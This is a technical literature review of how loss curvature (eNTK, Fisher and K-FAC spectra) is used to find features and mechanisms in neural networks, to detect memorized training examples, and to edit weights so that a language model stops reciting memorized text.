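Lin's last experiment used Gemma-3-270M, a small 18-layer language model from Google, and 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each of eight parts of speech, Lin chose 128 passages in which both the actual next word and the model's predicted word had that part of speech. A grammar program labeled the predicted words for six more properties, such as plural number and past tense.

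In every layer, Lin used Lanczos to compute the top 25 eNTK eigenvectors for the MLP block's output matrix, and also computed the top 25 PCA directions of the layer's activations. For each property, Lin picked the best direction on half the passages and tested it on the other half. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

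| Property of the predicted word | Best eNTK direction | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eNTK did better on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. With three other samples of passages, it did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13. The advantage is consistent but usually only a few hundredths.

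The eNTK's advantage over PCA may come from the activations it uses rather than from the gradients. For this matrix, the eNTK combines gradients with activations inside the MLP block, whereas the PCA baseline used the activations that pass between layers. Running PCA on the activations inside the block would test which explanation is right. The choice of properties may also help the eNTK, because every label describes the word the model is about to predict and the eNTK consists of derivatives of the model's predictions. A property of the text several sentences back would be a harder test.

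Each top-scoring direction was the best of 450 candidates. The comparison with PCA is fair because PCA also had 450 candidates, but a high score shows only that some eigenvector is related to the property. Lin stresses that the evidence is correlational. Showing that Gemma uses these directions would require moving the weights along them and checking whether the matching part of its grammar changes.

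### Examples that pull in opposite directions

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) started with training examples instead of a list of features. They trained an image classifier with gradients computed on the whole dataset and picked out the images whose loss rose or fell the most after a step.

These images fell into pairs of groups, such as planes and other objects, both against a blue sky. Weight changes that make the model associate sky with planes help the first group and hurt the second by a similar amount. Rosenfeld and Risteski call features such as the sky opposing signals. In text, one pair consisted of passages with a colon before "the" and passages with a colon before a line break.

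A small group of examples that share a feature can dominate the curvature while hardly affecting the average gradient. Suppose a classifier labels images as plane or other. Blue sky appears in 2% of the images, half of which show planes, and the model gives each of these images a 0.5 probability of being a plane. Suppose also that moving one unit along some direction raises the plane logit by 20 for these images. The slope of the loss is then −10 for the planes and +10 for the others, so the slopes cancel. But each image has curvature 0.5 × 0.5 × 20² = 100, so together they add 2 to the average curvature. If the same move raises the logit by only 0.2 for the remaining 98% of images, they add less than 0.01.

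Rosenfeld and Risteski measured each image's curvature along the top eigenvector of the full Hessian and found that it was consistently much larger for the opposing groups than for random images. They conclude that the outlying directions in the spectrum "are precisely the directions with opposing signals in the gradient".

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. During this kind of training, the weights bounce back and forth along the sharpest directions, so the images whose loss changes most are bound to be sensitive to those directions. The measurements also cover only the top eigenvector, and the researchers separated the groups by eye. A more independent test used an artificial image containing only the color of the sky. The model's prediction for it switched between plane and other classes from step to step, as the explanation predicts.

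In one image classifier, the top eigenvector lay mostly in the first convolutional layer, and in a small text transformer it lay mostly in the embedding layer. Meterez and colleagues found the head of their spectrum largely in the unembedding matrix. These results may be compatible, because the first concerns only the top eigenvector and the second concerns several thousand, and the models were trained with different methods.

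If sharp directions often correspond to strong, ambiguous cues, the top of a spectrum will tend to show shallow features, such as the blue sky that often accompanies a plane but does not define one. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, make a similar assumption about transformers that learn computer code, and report that their measurements support it. In their account, common local patterns such as separators occupy directions of high curvature, while the links between a variable and its definition occupy much flatter ones.

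### Splitting the Fisher matrix example by example

Averaging over examples discards information that could help separate features. In the earlier example, two features had gradients u and v at 60 degrees, and the eigenvectors of the averaged matrix could not match both because eigenvectors are perpendicular. But the matrix for any single example is either uu' or vv', so analyzing the examples separately could recover both directions exactly.

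Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, built a method on this idea. For each example i, they compute a separate Fisher matrix Fᵢ and approximate it as

Fᵢ ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼ'

All the examples share the vectors hⱼ, which need not be perpendicular. Each weight wᵢⱼ measures how much example i uses part j and can't be negative, so one part cannot cancel another. The algorithm alternates between improving the weights and improving the vectors. To save memory, it works with gradients randomly compressed to about 8,000 to 16,000 numbers each, then converts the finished vectors back into directions in the model's parameters.

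The method also scales every Fᵢ to the same size so that examples with unusually large matrices do not dominate the result. This keeps the directions in which each example is sensitive but discards most of the information about how sensitive it is, whereas a curvature spectrum ranks directions by sensitivity.

Matena and Raffel's current experiments apply the method to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, on four tasks. People looked at the examples that used each component most. They saw a possible or definite common theme for 78% of components in a task that sorts questions by topic and 90% in a trivia task, compared with 3% and 1% of randomly chosen groups of examples. One component responded to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to questions about the year someone died.

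The team then moved the model's weights along each part. The table shows how many times more the predictions changed on that part's top examples than on random examples.

| Method | Movie-review sentiment | Question topics | User requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative parts of Fisher matrices | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| Non-negative parts of gradients | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
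| Clusters of gradients | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| Perpendicular directions | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The method in the last row is the closest to a curvature spectrum. It takes a singular value decomposition of the gradients, which gives the eigenvectors of their average outer product. The gradients are computed for the model's top prediction instead of a sampled label, so the result is not quite the Fisher spectrum. Still, the low scores fit the expectation that perpendicular directions blend several features.

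A high ratio is partly built into the method, because the change in predictions is approximately ½d'Fᵢd for a weight change d, and the top examples for a part are the ones whose Fᵢ contains the most of it. The results still show that the directions survive compression and remain selective for steps large enough to change the predictions measurably. Matena and Raffel say that these experiments do not prove that the model carries out a particular algorithm.

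Sentiment labels allowed a more independent test because the decomposition never uses them. Without worked examples in its prompt, SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of movie-review phrases correctly. Matena and Raffel selected the parts whose top examples mostly shared a true label, then gave each phrase the label whose parts it used most. This raised accuracy to 88.7%, close to the 91.6% the model reached with six worked examples. The parts therefore captured information about sentiment that the model had but did not fully use in its answers. The same procedure gave 65.3% with perpendicular directions, although it suits them poorly because their coefficients can be negative.

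### Directions that only a few examples use

Chrisman and colleagues skip the Fisher matrix and look for a set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild each example's gradient. They get each gradient by pairing the input with another chosen at random and differentiating a measure of how far apart the model's two outputs are.

These gradients are closely related to curvature. With squared error and a reference output r, the gradient is proportional to J'(f − r), where f is the model's output. Averaging its outer product gives a matrix of the form J'MJ, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix with S replaced by M, a measure of how outputs differ. The method starts from much the same information as a spectrum, but finds directions that are each needed for few examples instead of perpendicular directions.

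The team tested the method on four small networks whose correct parts they knew in advance:

- In the five-feature network mentioned earlier, the directions matched the features but failed to rebuild 19% of the gradients, measured by length, probably because features that were active together interfered.
- A network that mixed ten inputs into ten outputs gave one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%. The mixing coefficients that the team read off from the directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).
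- A network with 30 inputs in six groups that switched on together gave one direction per group. The team had allowed for eight directions, and two stayed unused.
- A network that squared each of five inputs gave one direction per input, but with an error of 32%.

The last error may be mostly due to the settings. The team kept the strongest 10% of directions for every network, which for a set of five averages half a direction per example.

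Moving the weights along one direction changed mainly the matching output, even in the network that squared its inputs. Larger steps also affected other outputs, but much less than the matching one. The directions were therefore useful well beyond small changes to the weights.

In most of these tests, the team gave the algorithm the right number of directions, which wouldn't be known for a real model. When it could learn only three directions for the five squares, it found three of the inputs and missed the other two. When it had more directions than it needed, it still kept the inputs apart and left some directions unused.

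Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of an eight-million-weight language model trained on TinyStories into 100 directions. One direction mattered most after "Once upon", where it affected the probability of "a", and another after "Thank", where it affected "you". Both are among ten examples the researchers chose as their favorites. The directions left 40% of the gradients unexplained, and one was active in 41% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with a specialized function. The researchers had no independent list of mechanisms to compare the directions with.

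### Grouping weight pieces into mechanisms

The strongest evidence against using curvature to find mechanisms comes from a test with a known answer. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into many rank-one pieces. Unlike K-FAC's weight components, these pieces need not be perpendicular, and they can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train the pieces so that together they approximate the original weights, but only a few are necessary on any given input. For each input, a second network predicts each piece's causal importance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that removing the piece should not affect the output.

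Each piece belongs to a single matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices consists of several pieces. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, points out, finding whole mechanisms takes a further step that groups the pieces. There are several ways to decide which pieces belong together:

- Coactivation groups pieces that have high causal importance on the same inputs.
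- Fisher cosine groups pieces that affect the model's outputs in similar ways.
- K-FAC also takes the activations and gradients within the layers into account.

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, which compares ten such measures on 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms. Mayner had predicted that Fisher cosine would beat coactivation.

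The results were the opposite. The grouping score in the table (the adjusted Rand index) is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. The pair score is the probability that two pieces of the same mechanism look more alike than two pieces of different mechanisms, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Grouping score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
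| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |

K-FAC can score well on pairs but still produce bad groups, because most pairs do not belong together. Suppose there are 100 mechanisms of three pieces each. Only 300 of the 44,850 possible pairs share a mechanism. A cutoff that links 70% of those pairs and 5% of the rest gives 210 correct links and more than 2,200 wrong ones. K-FAC therefore contains information about which pieces belong together, but not enough to group them reliably.

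K-FAC's performance depended heavily on how researchers had obtained the pieces. It averaged 0.80 on the five decompositions made with the newer, adversarial method, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on the other 15. Coactivation averaged at least 0.97 in every family of networks.

These networks probably suit coactivation unusually well. Each mechanism handles one feature, so its pieces should all be necessary on the same inputs, and the decomposition itself trains the causal importance values. A different benchmark, made up of 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, removed that advantage. Coactivation scored about zero on it, while Fisher cosine scored 0.36 and K-FAC scored 0.31. Mayner cautions that coactivation carried no useful signal there, so the result shows only that Fisher cosine can recover groups in some constructed cases.

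Fisher cosine would merge two mechanisms that respond to unrelated inputs but have the same effect on the output. For example, one might detect an open bracket and the other an open quotation, and both might make a line break less likely. Coactivation would keep them separate. In constructed cases with identical effects and unrelated triggers, coactivation scored 0.48 higher than Fisher cosine. When the triggers were correlated, the difference fell to 0.22.

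These results weaken the idea that two directions belong to the same mechanism if they have similar effects on the outputs. They don't test curvature eigenvectors directly, because the pieces came from another method and Mayner used curvature only to judge how similar they were.

### The same comparison in a language model

Mayner repeated the comparison on the four-layer, 67-million-weight language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues had decomposed. They had split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these are ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 are active at any one position in a text.

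No one knows the true mechanisms of this model, so Mayner judged the groups by their effects. Mayner sorted the pieces into 1,024 groups with each measure, then ran the model with only some of the groups active and recorded how far its predictions moved from the original ones, measured as an area under a curve, where smaller is better. The area was 0.011 larger for both K-FAC and Fisher cosine than for coactivation, but only 0.007 larger for a control that ignores the direction of the gradients, so using the curvature information produced worse groups than this control did.

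The result was similar for two grammatical behaviors: closing brackets and other delimiters, and choosing the right possessive pronoun. For each behavior, Mayner removed the groups that each measure had identified as relevant. Removing the coactivation groups lowered the log-probability of the correct token by about 8 more than removing the K-FAC groups did.

The K-FAC groups' performance depended on the prompt. The correct continuation of "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" is "her". Switching all the pieces off lowered its log-probability, and activating only the coactivation groups recovered 99.9% of that drop, while activating only the K-FAC groups recovered 0.1%. On a prompt that needed a closing parenthesis, the K-FAC groups recovered 92%. The curvature-based groups disturbed unrelated text less, but groups with so little effect on the target behavior would probably have little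 effect elsewhere too.

The test has several limits. Mayner had planned to split the selection and test data by document, but the dataset doesn't record which document each passage came from. The final test, which Mayner specified before looking at its results, instead split 977 individual passages, so related passages could still appear in both sets. The pronoun test used only 16 prompts per run. A planned test of how pieces interact needed 256 matched pairs in each condition, but the coactivation groups supplied none. The scoring may also favor coactivation, because both the causal importance values and the test scores depend on what happens when pieces are switched off.

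## Curvature around individual memorized examples

Researchers have also measured curvature for individual training examples to see whether it identifies the ones a network has memorized. In image classifiers, memorized images tend to have higher curvature, but an image's total loss over training predicts memorization better. Most of these studies measure curvature with respect to the input, not the weights.

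### Why a memorized example might be sharp

A network can give a typical image and its neighbors the same answer, so the loss stays low when the image changes slightly. To memorize a mislabeled image, the network must give it a different answer from the images around it. Suppose the loss for its label is 0 at the image itself and 4 at neighboring images at a distance of 1. A parabola through these points has a second derivative of 8. If the neighbors were half as far away with the same loss, the second derivative would be 32.

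Memorized examples may have high curvature with respect to the weights because fitting a single example may depend on a precise combination of weights, which a small change can upset. This claim is separate from the one about curvature with respect to the input, but the literature often conflates them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes memorized samples as occupying sharp minima, measurable by the trace of a Hessian. This could refer to either kind of curvature, since training looks for minima in the weights, but many per-example Hessians are taken with respect to the input. Merullo and colleagues study curvature in the weights but cite *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024), which measures curvature with respect to the image.

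### The leave-one-out score

Most of the classifier studies compare curvature with a measure of memorization that Vitaly Feldman proposed in 2019. An example's score is the probability that a network predicts its assigned label after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. If networks predict an unusual image's assigned label 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 5% of the time when they haven't, its score is 0.90. A typical image might have probabilities of 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01.

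Retraining once for every image would take too much compute, so Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and compared those trained on a given image with those that were not. They published scores for two standard image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These networks memorize labels, which is different from a language model reciting a passage.

### The first image studies

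Garg and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to an image, then recomputed it for ten slightly perturbed copies. They squared the length of each change in the gradient and averaged the results over the copies and over all of training. The resulting curvature scores had a cosine similarity with leave-one-out memorization scores of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, and computing them took one training run instead of thousands.

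These figures are less impressive than they look, because cosine similarity does not subtract the averages. Two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Real scores are distributed differently, so the baseline here is not exactly 0.75. A correlation coefficient would have avoided the problem. The team also chose the perturbation size that gave the best match with the same leave-one-out scores.

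In a second test, they gave 1% of the images random wrong labels and ranked all the images by curvature. The AUROC for finding the wrong labels was 0.974 on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, and 0.909 on CIFAR-100. Ranking by low confidence gave 0.842 and 0.850. With 10% of labels wrong, a cross-validation method called Confident Learning did slightly better than curvature on both datasets. Among ImageNet images, 45 of the 100 with the highest curvature in a network trained without weight decay belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. But mislabeled images are difficult as well as memorized, so neither result shows whether curvature detects difficulty or memorization.

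### A bound on memorization

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, offer a theoretical explanation, again for curvature with respect to the input. They prove that

memorization ≤ curvature / L + c

where L is the largest possible loss. The curvature is measured at the example, but in a network trained without it. If that network has a low loss on a similar training image, and the loss curves little between the two, then its loss on the missing image is also low. Training on the missing image would therefore have changed little.

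Under this bound, low curvature can rule out memorization, but high curvature does not imply it. For realistic networks, however, the bound guarantees nothing, because the constant c includes a term for the gap between training and test loss, multiplied by about four times the number of training images. With 50,000 images, a gap of 0.1% of L makes this term about 200, while a memorization score can never exceed 1.

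The argument relies on experiments instead. The team sorted images into 50 bins by leave-one-out score and plotted each bin's average score against its highest curvature. The points lay close to a line, especially for CIFAR-100. Using the maximum makes sense for testing an upper bound, but it hides how much curvature varies among images with the same score.

They also link both quantities to differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. If training on an image leads a network to label it correctly with probability p, training without that image must do so with probability at least pe^(−ε). The leave-one-out score therefore cannot exceed 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.095 for ε = 0.1 and 0.63 for ε = 1. In the experiments, networks trained with weaker privacy had higher average curvature. Most of them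 used an ε of 5 or more, which puts the limit on the score at 0.993 or above, close to its maximum of 1.

### Comparison with the loss

Much the same group later found a simpler measure that works better. In *Towards Memorization Estimation*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) add up each image's loss over all of training. Hard images have higher totals because their loss stays high for longer. The table shows how three measures correlate with the leave-one-out scores.

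| Measure | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorized | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Loss summed over training | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

On ImageNet, even the final loss did better than curvature. Curvature was nearly useless for ranking the most memorized images by how memorized they were, although its cosine similarity with the scores was still 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on ImageNet. Summed loss was slightly better at finding mislabeled images, with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.990, compared with 0.972 to 0.989 for curvature. Curvature also took about 14 times as much compute.

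Other measures taken during training also work well. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* ranks examples by how much their loss varies over training. Of the top 1%, 92% were among the examples most exposed to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* accumulates the gradient with respect to the input, which needs no second derivatives.

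### Training on an image lowers its curvature

In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy (2024) found that image classifiers had higher input curvature on average for images outside the training set than for training images. This is evidence against the idea that high curvature comes from the fit to a memorized image, because training on an image should then increase the curvature around it.

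Confidence explains at least part of this. Suppose that near an image, the logit for its label, relative to the only other class, changes linearly with the pixels, with a gradient of length 10. The curvature of the loss is then 100 × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the label. It is 25 at p = 0.5, 0.99 at p = 0.99 and 0.01 at p = 0.9999. For the curvature at p = 0.9999 to match that at p = 0.5, the logit would have to be 50 times as sensitive to the pixels. Curvature with respect to the weights also contains the factor p(1 − p), so the loss on a confidently memorized example can be very flat with respect to either the pixels or the weights.

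Garg and colleagues observed this decline during training. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of training images rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then fell, while the average curvature of validation images kept rising. They attribute the fall to the network's growing confidence, and they average each image's curvature over training to avoid it. That average may therefore partly measure how long the network stayed uncertain about an image, which the loss summed over training measures more directly. The images with the highest leave-one-out scores had higher curvature than average at every stage, but they may just be harder to classify.

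*Curvature Clues* uses the difference in curvature between seen and unseen images for membership inference. It trains dozens of extra networks, some with a given image and some without, and checks which group the target network's curvature around that image more closely resembles. Comparing networks on the same image holds its difficulty fixed. The table compares the attack's AUROC with that of two loss-based attacks.

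| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.632 | 0.821 | 0.604 |
| Loss compared with networks that had not seen the image | 0.758 | 0.909 | 0.673 |
| Curvature compared with both groups of networks | 0.775 | 0.935 | 0.688 |

Most of the improvement over plain loss comes from comparing each image's result with its results in other networks. Curvature adds 0.015 to 0.026, and some of that may come from using a mirrored copy of each image. The team also used mirrored copies in one rival attack, but apparently not in the two in the table.

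### Sharpness in diffusion models

For diffusion models, researchers usually measure how sharply the log-probability curves around an image. If a pixel's values across generated images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the curvature along that pixel is 1/0.1², or 100, compared with 1 for a standard deviation of 1. The log-probability therefore curves very sharply around a training image that the model always reproduces.

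A prompt asking for a black background also produces pixels that hardly vary, even without memorization. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, remove this effect by subtracting the curvature of a less closely fitted model, such as the same model run without the prompt. They tested the method on the image generator Stable Diffusion, using masks that mark the memorized parts of each image, and it located those parts better than an earlier attention-based method. They also show that a widely used first-order measure, the difference between the gradients of the log-probability with and without the prompt, approximates the difference in curvature. A detector can therefore subtract a baseline without computing second derivatives.

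A single number for total curvature also discards information about direction. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) show in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* that the length of the gradient difference works best when an image is still mostly noise and curvature is about equal in all directions. When the image is nearly finished, curvature varies by direction and the length separates memorized prompts less well. They therefore add the angle between the prompt's effect and the gradient without a prompt. Their detector outperformed others that work before any noise has been removed, and was about five times as fast as the best of them.

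Sule and colleagues, who use the curvature of the training loss instead, come closest to a leave-one-out test. They removed the ten most memorized images from training sets of 128 and 1,024 images and trained new models. For most of training, the new model's curvature at a missing image roughly followed the difference between the original and new models' losses on that image. Late in training, the curvature rose while the loss difference kept falling. Because all ten images were heavily memorized, the test cannot show whether curvature distinguishes memorized images from others.

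### Weights and language models

Linear regression shows what curvature in the weights can reveal about one example. With squared-error loss, an example with input x has curvature matrix xx', whose only nonzero eigenvalue is the squared length of x. Training on the example multiplies its prediction error by 1 − h, where

h = x'(Σⱼ xⱼxⱼ')⁻¹x

and the sum runs over all the training examples, including this one. Statisticians call h the leverage. Suppose x has length 10. If no other example uses its direction, h is 1, and the model fits the example perfectly, whatever its label. If 999 other examples of the same length lie along that direction, h is 0.001, and training on this one barely changes its error. Its own curvature is 100 in both cases. Memorization depends on how sharp an example is compared with the rest of the data, which per-example curvature alone does not measure.

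*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives a related result for linear models, in which an example's exposure to membership inference depends on its leverage and loss. The nearest equivalent in a deep network is an example's influence on itself, which, like leverage, is calculated by dividing by the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset.

Recent memorization detectors for language models rely mainly on loss and probabilities. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) splits the changes in a sequence's loss across training steps and weights. In the Pythia models, this decomposition predicted memorization better than the loss did, especially early in training and in larger models. The method uses gradients with respect to the weights, but not curvature.

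*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is correct, both models usually give the token a high probability, which reveals little about whether the text was in the fine-tuning data. Tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly are more informative when fine-tuning has still raised the correct token's probability. Fisher curvature also tends to be largest where a model is uncertain, but it is large there for unseen text too, so a curvature detector for text would probably also need a reference model.

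### Separating memorization from difficulty and confidence

Difficulty is the easiest alternative explanation to test. Researchers can measure an example's curvature in models trained with and without that example, and use the difference. If the curvature around an image is equally high in both, it comes from the image, not from memorization. To test rarity, they can write new passages, randomly assign each to appear zero, one, ten or a hundred times in training, and check whether curvature changes with the number of copies.

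Training on an example changes the model's confidence in it, so confidence needs a separate control. One can compare seen and unseen tokens to which the model gives the same probability, or measure the sensitivity of the logits, which leaves out the factor p(1 − p). If the difference in curvature disappears once confidence is controlled for, curvature is an indirect measure of confidence.

The test set should also include predictable text that was not in the training data, such as a list of consecutive numbers. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a low loss on a string can come from learning the language in general. It therefore compares the model's loss on the string with the lowest loss that a second model, trained without the string, reaches at any point in training. Using the second model's final loss instead can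 exaggerate memorization, because its loss on the string rises again as it begins to memorize other text.

The correlations on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet evaluate curvature and each loss measure separately, so curvature could still add information that loss lacks. To test this, researchers can predict leave-one-out scores from final loss, summed loss and the loss of a model that never saw the example, then add curvature and see whether the predictions improve on new examples.

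## Experiments that edit weights by curvature

Deleting the flattest weight components from three layers of a language model stops it from reciting most of its memorized text, but makes it worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Other researchers have trained new facts into flat directions with little harm to the model's general abilities. Both results suggest that few inputs depend on flat directions. Curvature may not be the best way to find memorized text, because deleting the smallest singular values of the weights works about as well in the larger of the two models tested.

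### How the edit works

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public. Their method has four steps and involves no further training:

1. Compute K-FAC's activation matrix A and gradient matrix B for each MLP matrix W from about 20 million tokens of text.
2. Write W as a sum of weight components, each built from one eigenvector of B and one of A and multiplied by its coefficient Cᵢⱼ.
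3. Rank the components by λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues, and keep them from the top down until they hold a chosen share of the total curvature.
4. Set all other coefficients to zero and add up what remains.

Suppose B has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50. The choice of components does not depend on their coefficients, so keeping at least 60% of the total curvature always means keeping only the first component, and keeping at least 75% means keeping the first two.

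The best setting for the 7B model kept 60% of the curvature in the two matrices that expand the vector in each MLP block of layers 23 to 25. That 60% may lie in a much smaller share of the components. If curvature fell in proportion to 1/rank, roughly as Meterez and colleagues found in the tail of a smaller model, about 31,000 of 45 million components would hold 60% of it.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

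The edit relies on dilution, in which averaging curvature over many passages flattens directions that are sharp for only one. If 1,000 passages each have a private direction with curvature 100, and all share a direction with curvature 1, each private direction has an average curvature of only 0.1, compared with 1 for the shared direction.

Although the curvature of each private direction is diluted, the 1,000 private directions together have a curvature of 100, compared with 1 for the shared direction. Keeping 60% of the total curvature would keep the shared direction and 596 of the private ones. With 1,000 shared directions instead of one, the same rule would keep 660 shared directions and delete every private one. The edit therefore works as intended only if shared mechanisms account for most of the curvature.

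Before editing any weights, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized text activates the flat end of the spectrum more than ordinary text does. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, the bottom half of the eigenvectors had 23.1% higher activation on memorized text, and the top 10% had 26% higher activation on ordinary text. This comparison, which used only the activation eigenvectors, shows that the two kinds of text produce different inputs to the layer, but it doesn't show that recitation depends on the difference.

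### Effects on recitation

To test the edit, the team collected 1,000 passages from the training data that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. They used half to choose the settings and half for testing. They also tested 512 historical quotations that they had not used to choose the settings, using the last eight tokens of each.

They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that uses passages to forget and text to preserve to learn which individual weights to switch off. The third method in the table deletes the smallest singular values of weight matrices and uses no data to choose what to delete.

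| Model and method | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B, original | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
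| 1B, singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The K-FAC edit carried over to the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet did, which is the strongest evidence that the edit affects memorized text in general. But it also made the model's predictions substantially worse. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. This adds 0.18 to the loss per token and lowers the probability of the correct token by about 17% on average (geometric mean).

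Exact recitation is a fragile measure, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a complete success for the edit. If an edit changed each token independently with a probability of 7%, 3% of the 48-token passages and 56% of the eight-token quotations would remain intact. The K-FAC edit had a larger effect than this, with an average edit distance between the model's output and the original passage of 70% of the passage's length. But a single early error can change the rest of a continuation, so a large distance doesn't prove that the model has lost the whole passage.

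Some of the text was still recoverable, as the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens when the team shifted where the prompt began. They also tested only greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which counts a passage as recovered if any of 21 outputs, produced by greedy decoding, beam search or sampling, comes close to the original. Its method changes the output of a few MLP neurons, one passage at a time, and left 24% of 634 passages recoverable in an earlier OLMo model. The 3.4% for the K-FAC edit might be considerably higher under such a test.

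Hakimi and colleagues also show how easily researchers can overcount memorized passages. They first looked for passages where the model predicted many of the next tokens correctly when given the true preceding text at every step. The model reproduced only 634 of these 6,831 candidates when generating the text on its own. Merullo and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring all 48 predictions to be correct, which means that greedy generation produces the same tokens.

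Their criterion includes text that a model could predict without memorizing it. One of their randomly chosen examples is a list of numbers that rise by ten, and the edited model continued the pattern with only a small error. Other samples suggest that the edited model retains often-repeated text better. The edited 7B model still recited the opening of the US Constitution, but it lost a line from *Macbeth* and added "London" to the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. Dilution predicts this result if the Constitution appears more often in the training data, but a handful of prompts is weak evidence.

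### Effects on other abilities

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B model on standard benchmarks, including open-book questions, where the prompt contains the answer, and closed-book questions, where the model must recall it.

| Task | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
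| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the relation between a company and its chief executive, but changed by only a few points on common relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. This fits the dilution argument, because few passages in the training data would use a rare fact.

BalancedSubnet, the supervised method, did less damage to factual recall and arithmetic than the K-FAC edit. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.9% with BalancedSubnet and to 59.8% with the K-FAC edit. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 67.5% to 61.0% with BalancedSubnet and to 44.7% with the K-FAC edit. Suppressing a known list of passages can therefore be done with less damage than the K-FAC edit causes, although that edit has a broader effect.

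The logic scores aren't corrected for guessing, so they can overstate how much ability the model keeps after the edit. On a test of whether an argument is valid, accuracy fell from 54% to 52%. The edited model kept 96% of its original score, but guessing alone would give 50%, so its margin above chance fell from 4 points to 2. The improvement on Boolean expressions, from 76.4% to 81.2%, amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 250. Tasks where the original model did well give clearer evidence of how the edit affects logic. For example, when working out who is lying in a chain of statements, the model scored 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after.

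Arithmetic losses also varied more than the summary range shows. On a multistep arithmetic test, editing reduced accuracy from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original score.

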